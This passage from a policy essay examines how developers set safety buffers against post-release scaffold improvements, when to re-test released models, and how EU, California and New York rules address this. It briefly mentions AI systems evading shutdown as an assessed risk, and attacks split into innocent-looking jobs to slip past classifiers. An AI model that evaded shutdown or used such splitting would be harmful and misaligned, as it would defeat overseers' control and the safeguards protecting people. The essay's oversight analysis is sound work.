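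A lone amateur and a state might both want to misuse the same model, which has a horizon of 1.7 hours. The amateur has a weekend, a free scaffold and $100 for tokens, while the state has a year, a team of engineers and a private list of software flaws.

A state can get far more from a model than its evaluators do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper, and less on the others. A state could spend a hundred times that effort. Secret data could also help. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would.

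But the state already employs expert hackers, so a model must be much more capable before it adds to what the state can do. Suppose, using invented figures, that the dangerous horizon is 8 hours for the amateur and 32 for the state, and that the amateur can add one doubling and the state three. The amateur raises the model's horizon from 1.7 hours to 3.4 and the state raises it to 13.6, so the inability claim holds for both. A developer that compares the state's 13.6 hours with the amateur's threshold of 8 will raise a false alarm. The opposite mistake is more serious. A model with a six-hour horizon would be dangerous with either actor, reaching 12 hours with the amateur and 48 with the state, but a developer that compared the amateur's 12 hours with the state's threshold of 32 would wrongly judge it safe.

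This reasoning assumes that amateurs do not have access to the state's scaffold. If the scaffold leaks, they can use it at once, and comparing 13.6 hours with the 8-hour threshold is then correct. A developer that relies on separate figures for each kind of attacker needs to keep watching for leaks.

### The claim that testing before release will fall short

Goemans and colleagues suggest a similar standard for elicitation. Developers would ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" instead of looking for a model's absolute limit. The researchers doubt that even this standard is enough, because developers may be unable to anticipate everything users will do.

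Goemans and colleagues also claim more broadly that eliciting a model's abilities before release may, on its own, "become structurally inefficient". A developer pays for its own search for good scaffolds, and each search costs more as scaffolds and token budgets grow. After release, thousands of outsiders search in parallel at little cost to themselves, and their discoveries spread. Goemans and colleagues distinguish this from two other problems, that developers can't protect a model against an ability they have found and that the harm from missing one ability grows. They expect developers to keep testing, though the returns may fall.

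This position paper relies largely on examples. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would have to pay for more testing before release, though the paper also suggests costly duties for companies after release. The strongest evidence against it is the competition experiment, in which elaborate scaffolds added nothing to a well-trained model. If developers' training already achieves most of what scaffolds could add, testing before release remains efficient for the tasks that training covers.

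Goemans and colleagues consider two objections. They largely accept the first, that the base model still limits what scaffolds and computation can achieve, and so grant that some g exists. The second is that the proposed alternatives are premature or unworkable, because rules for companies can turn into box-ticking, too many businesses build on AI models for anyone to supervise them all, and cloud providers face legal and technical obstacles to monitoring their customers. They admit these problems but think it unwise to wait until testing has plainly failed before preparing alternatives.

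The second objection can count for or against buffers. If nobody can monitor scaffolds well after release, the buffer has to be larger, because nothing else will protect against an unexpected improvement.

### Other ways to set a buffer

A developer can use buffers without relying on a single fixed number. The table applies five buffer designs to the model with a horizon of 1.7 hours, a threshold of 8 hours and a new test due in six months. The model is 2.2 doublings below the threshold, and every design except the last includes half a doubling for noise. The gains in the table are illustrative.

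| Design | Buffer in doublings | Does the model pass? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed number | 2 | yes | ignores differences between models |
| Scaled to the measured rate | 1 at the slow rate, 2 at the fast one | yes | lags behind sudden gains |
| High percentile of possible gains | 3.5 | no | too little data on rare gains |
| Separate figure for each attacker | 1.5 for the amateur, 3.5 for the state | yes, for both | fails if scaffolds leak |
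| Read from the causes of failure | small for model B, large for model A | B yes, A no | depends on testers' judgment |

A developer can track how fast scaffolds improve existing models and set the buffer to cover the improvement expected before the next test. Google DeepMind's promise to adjust its alert threshold if progress outpaces the buffer is a loose version of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, gave the policy containing that promise only 25% for how it accounts for later enhancements. The review called for details of the enhancements the company had considered and the forecasts it had used to check that its buffer was wide enough.

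A rate measured over the recent past can be a very poor guide to future improvement. A developer that based its buffer on the quiet months before LATS appeared would have set it at zero just before the largest jump in Lifland and colleagues' series.

A developer can set the buffer at a high percentile of its estimated range of gains, so that it covers all but the least likely. Suppose experts give a 70% chance that six months of new scaffolds will add half a doubling, a 20% chance of 1.5 doublings and a 10% chance of three. The average is a little under one doubling, but a developer that wants 95% confidence must allow for three. This design accounts for rare jumps, and the developer can choose the percentile to match the harm it is trying to prevent.

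The percentile should cover the model's whole time on sale. If a model stays just below its alert threshold for five years, with a test every six months and a 5% chance of an excessive gain each time, the chance of at least one excessive gain is about 40%. Researchers have been building scaffolds for language models only since about 2020, which gives roughly a dozen six-month periods, too few to estimate the size of a one-in-twenty gain. So in practice the percentile would come from expert judgment, and the developer would choose the experts.

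A developer could set a separate buffer for each type of attacker and period. This avoids the mismatch between a state's skill and an amateur's threshold. It also lets the developer honestly make a modest claim, such as that no amateur could make its model dangerous within six months, and rely on security against theft for the rest. However, this design needs more estimates than the others, and Anthropic has conceded that it knows little about attackers' skills.

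*The causes of failure.* Testers read the failed runs and allow for the failures that someone could fix, much as METR's elicitation guidelines ask them to do when they adjust a score. Only this design separates model A from model B. However, in a long attack, testers see only the failure that stopped the model, so they don't know whether the remaining steps are easy or include a harder obstacle. Testers may also misjudge what a scaffold can fix. The scaffolds that Qian and colleagues studied used code to replace unreliable reasoning that many testers would have classed as a real limit of the model.

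The designs work better together. A developer could read the failed runs to estimate how much a given attacker might gain, then set the buffer at a high percentile of the remaining range. The result would differ from model to model, so the developer would lose the main advantage of a fixed number, which is that staff can't adjust it. It could recover part of that advantage by publishing the method in advance, including how testers classify failures and which percentile applies, and by having outsiders classify a sample of the runs. A fixed number would still be useful as a minimum, because the people calculating the buffer work for a company that wants to release the model.

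## Testing again after release

A developer that tests its model only once needs a buffer wide enough for every improvement in scaffolding until it withdraws the model. If it tests again every few months with the newest scaffolds, the buffer has to cover only the gains that could occur before the next test and while the developer responds to the results.

### The buffer between two tests

Let I be the re-test interval and R the response time, both in months. R runs from the day a round of tests begins until better safeguards are working or the model is off sale. It counts because customers go on improving their scaffolds while the tests run and while managers argue about the results. If scaffolds can add at most r doublings a month to the model's time horizon, and the test is uncertain by n doublings, the buffer B must satisfy

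B ≥ r × (I + R) + n

The developer's model from the earlier worked example has a horizon of 1.7 hours and a threshold of eight hours, which leaves 2.2 doublings of room. The developer assumes the fast rate of one doubling every four months, so r is 0.25 doublings per month, and allows half a doubling for noise. Suppose a round of tests takes one month and new safeguards take two more. With a test every six months, the buffer must cover nine months of improvement plus noise, or 0.25 × 9 + 0.5 = 2.75 doublings, so the model fails. It narrowly passed with a six-month interval in the earlier example only because that calculation assumed the developer could act on the day of the test.

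| Re-test interval | Response time | Buffer needed | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 4.25 doublings | 25 minutes |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2.75 doublings | 1.2 hours |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2 doublings | 2 hours |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1.5 doublings | 2.8 hours |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 doubling | 4 hours |

Shortening the response time by a month shrinks the buffer as much as shortening the interval between tests by a month, and it may cost less. A developer can build its classifiers early and leave them switched off until a test shows they are needed.

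Testing again does not restore the buffer. Suppose the developer tests every three months and needs another three months to respond, so it needs a buffer of two doublings. At the first re-test, the best new scaffold has raised the horizon to 1.9 hours, which leaves 2.07 doublings before eight hours. At the second, the horizon is 2.2 hours and only 1.86 doublings remain, so the developer must act, although the model is still far from eight hours. It can start installing safeguards, or it can test every month, which cuts the buffer it needs to 1.5 doublings and lets it wait until the horizon reaches 2.8 hours. Re-testing lets the developer subtract the gain it measured instead of assuming the fast rate. If it had assumed that rate and never tested again, it would have had to withdraw the model after seven months, however little scaffolds had improved.

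The formula protects the developer only if r is an upper limit, and a sudden jump like the one LATS brought in 2023 would exceed that limit. The re-test must also use new scaffolds, because repeating March's tests with March's scaffold will give the same score, apart from noise. At AISI's prices, our developer's 70 tasks cost about $3,500 per scaffold, so testing ten scaffolds every month would cost around $420,000 a year.

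### What should set off a new test

Testing on fixed dates is the easiest to audit, but a scaffold that appears the day after a test can spread until the next one. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose continuous evaluation, in which developers re-assess released models when new techniques emerge. They add X and Reddit to their 2024 list of leaderboards, code repositories and preprint sites to follow, and they name Cybench, a hacking benchmark, among the leaderboards. They also suggest that developers work with outside firms to monitor how customers use models, and share intelligence about attackers. They do not propose how large a jump in performance should trigger a test.

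A new top score on a leaderboard is a noisy signal of scaffold improvement because it often comes from a new scaffold and a new model together. To separate the two, the developer has to find two entries that use the same model, preferably its own. This gets harder with time, because scaffold builders have a strong incentive to move to the newest models while the older model stays on sale. Most agent benchmarks also measure programming rather than hacking. A simpler rule would be to download any scaffold that does unusually well and run it on the 70 hacking tasks, which costs little enough to do several times a month.

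The developer knows about some new tools in advance because it makes them. If it raises its own product's token limit or adds a browser, it can test the change before customers get it. Goemans and colleagues would extend this testing to other companies. They argue that when a third party's coding assistant is much more capable than the model inside it, the third party is best placed to take some responsibility and could run its own dangerous-capability tests. The third party has the scaffold before anyone else does. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to find the few such companies that matter.

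An incident is the clearest trigger for retesting, but it is also the latest. Leaderboards will not show a scaffold that a state-sponsored group builds for its own espionage, as one group did on Claude Code in 2025.

There is little public evidence that anyone re-tests released models in this way. The closest example is METR's trial of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in Codex and Claude Code. Both models were already on sale, but the trial was a single comparison on software tasks. Outsiders therefore have almost no data for checking whether 0.25 doublings a month is a safe value for r on a hacking test.

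### Claims with an end date

A developer that re-tests can also make a more modest claim that covers only the time until the next test. METR made a claim of this kind in its 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, concluding that further development would pose low risk over the next six months if trends held. The claim covered AI systems that speed up AI research more than tenfold and AI systems that gather resources and evade shutdown on their own. It did not cover misuse, help with weapons, or sabotage within AI companies. METR also wrote that it could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from a new algorithm or an especially large training run.

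METR measured the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times to get a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models, and projected each one forward. It allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had used equally capable models internally some time before the release. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what either danger requires, partly because agents do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. Its buffer therefore allowed about 2.3 doublings for growth, plus another 0.6 between the projected horizon and 20 hours.

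To check its measurement, METR tried two other scaffolds. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold gave a horizon of less than an hour, and a simple scaffold that condenses its own history also appeared to do worse than METR's. The comparison was rough because the task sets differed. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before publication.

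In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by Cotra's estimate, though with wide uncertainty. METR's forecast was for OpenAI's models, so this did not disprove it, but the projection METR had called aggressive was only slightly above the estimate for a competitor's released model.

METR was forecasting new models, but our developer could make a claim with the same parts about a model already on sale. It could say that until the end of September, nobody with less than $10,000 and no secret data can use scaffolds to raise the model's hacking horizon to eight hours, provided scaffolds add no more than one doubling every four months. It could add that the claim expires early if any scaffold adds more than half a doubling in the developer's own tests. A customer or regulator can tell when such a claim has expired, which isn't possible if the developer only says the model is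 "well below the threshold".

### When a re-test fails

A developer whose model reaches the alert threshold still has the safety margin it reserved for responding, so it can begin with mild measures and withdraw the model only as a last resort. It can train the model to refuse more requests and put classifiers in front of it, although a scaffold that divides an attack into small, innocent-looking jobs may get past both. It can also limit hacking-related work to vetted customers, or cap the tokens each account may use. A cap weakens scaffolds that rely on many attempts but also hurts honest customers with large jobs. Once the developer relies on any of these safeguards, it has given up its inability claim and must show that the safeguards work.

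Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would first halt deployment to new customers. If it then found a "safety emergency" among existing uses, it would rapidly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Anthropic wrote that, because of the buffer, "de-deployment should not be necessary in the majority of deployment cases".

In the comments on the post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reader asked why withdrawal seemed unlikely. A reply from Anthropic's side explained that the company had set its thresholds low enough that the first models to pass the tests should not pose serious risks "without improved fine-tuning or agent-scaffolding", and that it would test for such improvements every three months. The reply added that further training and classifiers could probably contain many of the risks that might emerge.

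So the buffer was meant to work alongside frequent re-tests, not to make withdrawal unnecessary on its own. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and doubled the interval between re-tests. Of the reasons in the reply, the one about safeguards has held up best, since Anthropic now relies on classifiers for its strongest models.

Companies can also find it easier to revise a promise to stop than to keep it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an advocate of the 2026 rewrite points out that Anthropic could always change its policy, and acknowledges that the company had let people think it had bound itself to pause. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic does not have to stop selling a model after a bad result. According to GovAI, it may base a decision to proceed partly on marginal risk, meaning how much its model adds to dangers that would exist without it. Its board and the Long-Term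 Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the decision.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no response can undo the release, so I + R in the formula gives way to L, the length of time for which the model remains worth an attacker's trouble. The buffer must also cover f, the gain from fine-tuning by people who hold the weights:

B ≥ r × L + f + n

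Suppose L is two years and fine-tuning adds one doubling. At the slow rate of one doubling a year, the buffer must be 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 doublings, and the developer should not publish any model with a horizon above 42 minutes. At the fast rate, the buffer must be 7.5 doublings, and the limit falls below three minutes. Gains on one unchanged model will probably slow down long before they add six doublings, so the three-minute limit is too strict. Our model's 1.7-hour horizon is over even the 42-minute limit, but the developer could sell access to the model through an interface and test it every three months.

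The developer might argue for a shorter L. Open models have recently matched closed ones within four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests, so attackers may soon have a better open model to use instead of this one. With L at six months and the slow rate, the buffer is two doublings and the model passes. I find this argument uncomfortable because it makes the safety of one release depend on what other companies publish next. If they all reason this way, each relies on the next company's release to make its own model irrelevant, while the capability available to everyone keeps rising.

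The developer would do better to learn more about r before giving up control. It could sell access to the model through an interface for a year and re-test it regularly, so that outsiders search for better scaffolds while the developer can still withdraw the model. The developer itself would have to measure the gain from fine-tuning, since customers often can't change the model through an interface.

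Re-tests remain useful after a model is published because they can warn defenders. Goemans and colleagues stress *societal resilience*, or preparing society to withstand misuse, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen what they sell. They also discuss monitoring by cloud companies, which might be justified in checking a customer's logs after an unusual surge in computing and a warning from a classifier. They concede that nobody has studied in depth whether this is feasible. Monitoring customers who run their own copy of a model on rented hardware might require advances in *confidential computing*, which protects data while a machine processes it. Cloud monitoring would miss attackers who use their own machines.

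Theft of a model's weights leaves the developer with the same problem as publishing them, so a developer that can't protect a model well should keep the buffer it would need if it published the weights. For most models that buffer would be very expensive, so it makes more sense to spend the money on security.

### What the EU Code requires

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the rule that comes closest to requiring a safety buffer for scaffolds. Developers can choose to follow the Code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its chairs said they had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

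Companies that sign the chapter must define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one level the model has not reached, and must include a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. This single margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", including those from later scaffolds, as well as for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability and safeguards that people may get around. The Code sets no figure and only requires the margin to be "appropriate". A sample framework that METR (2025) based on the Code uses the same word.

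However, the company must give the EU's AI Office details of the margin and list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The company could meet the second requirement with a claim like the one above, which specifies a date, an attacker's budget and a rate of improvement.

The requirements for tests are more specific. Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, for instance by adapting the model's scaffolding, tools and computing power. They must put in at least as much effort as the attackers they are considering. They must also match the scaffolds that people will probably use with the model, including those already used with similar models. This should shrink the elicitation gap, but the safety margin must still cover scaffolds that don't exist yet.

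After release, the European Commission's Code combines several of the triggers discussed above:

- Companies run lighter, often automated tests at points they choose in advance, which they may define by time, computation at run time or the tools a model can reach.
- They monitor the model in use. The suggested methods include public leaderboards and watching code repositories, malware and forums.
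- They give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, so outsiders could run new scaffolds on it themselves.
- They update their report, and repeat the full assessment, when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety has materially weakened. Examples include new tools, more computation at run time and a change in the systems people build around the model.

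If the company makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before selling the result. If a customer publishes a better scaffold, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to update its assessment. Under the Code, 20 business days is suitable for most tests, so at least a month passes before any work on safeguards starts. If the company then finds the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, or add protections, and assess it again.

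Companies must also update the report every six months, but only for their most capable models on the market. Those models often depend on safeguards, while developers are more likely to make inability claims about their weaker models. Companies may also skip the update if the model's capabilities have not changed, which is hard to know without a new test. The general duty to react when the case for a model's safety weakens still applies to the weaker models, but it relies on somebody noticing the change.

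The Code requires less for published weights. It suggests holding them back at first as one possible safeguard. A company no longer has to keep the weights secure once anyone can download them, and it may also skip those security measures for a model less capable than an existing open one. Monitoring ends when the company stops offering the model, even though copies remain in use.

### California and New York

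The American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and lawmakers copied its framework requirements from California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

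Neither list of required topics includes a safety margin or a new test of a model already on sale. In California, the framework has to cover assessments made as part of the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York uses the same wording. Developers must review the framework at least once a year (DLA Piper, 2025), but they can do this without testing any model. Both states require a new public report when a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model. A customer's scaffold doesn't modify the model, so it would not normally require a new report.

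Two provisions of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), could matter for scaffolds. Harm from a model combined with other software still counts as a catastrophic risk if the model materially contributed to it and the harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report such harm within 72 hours, so the law responds to scaffolds only after the harm has occurred.

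The other provision forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If our developer kept advertising that its model could not carry out a serious attack after its own re-test had shown otherwise, it might break this rule. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A developer that never re-tests could use that defence more easily, so the rule gives companies some reason not to re-test.
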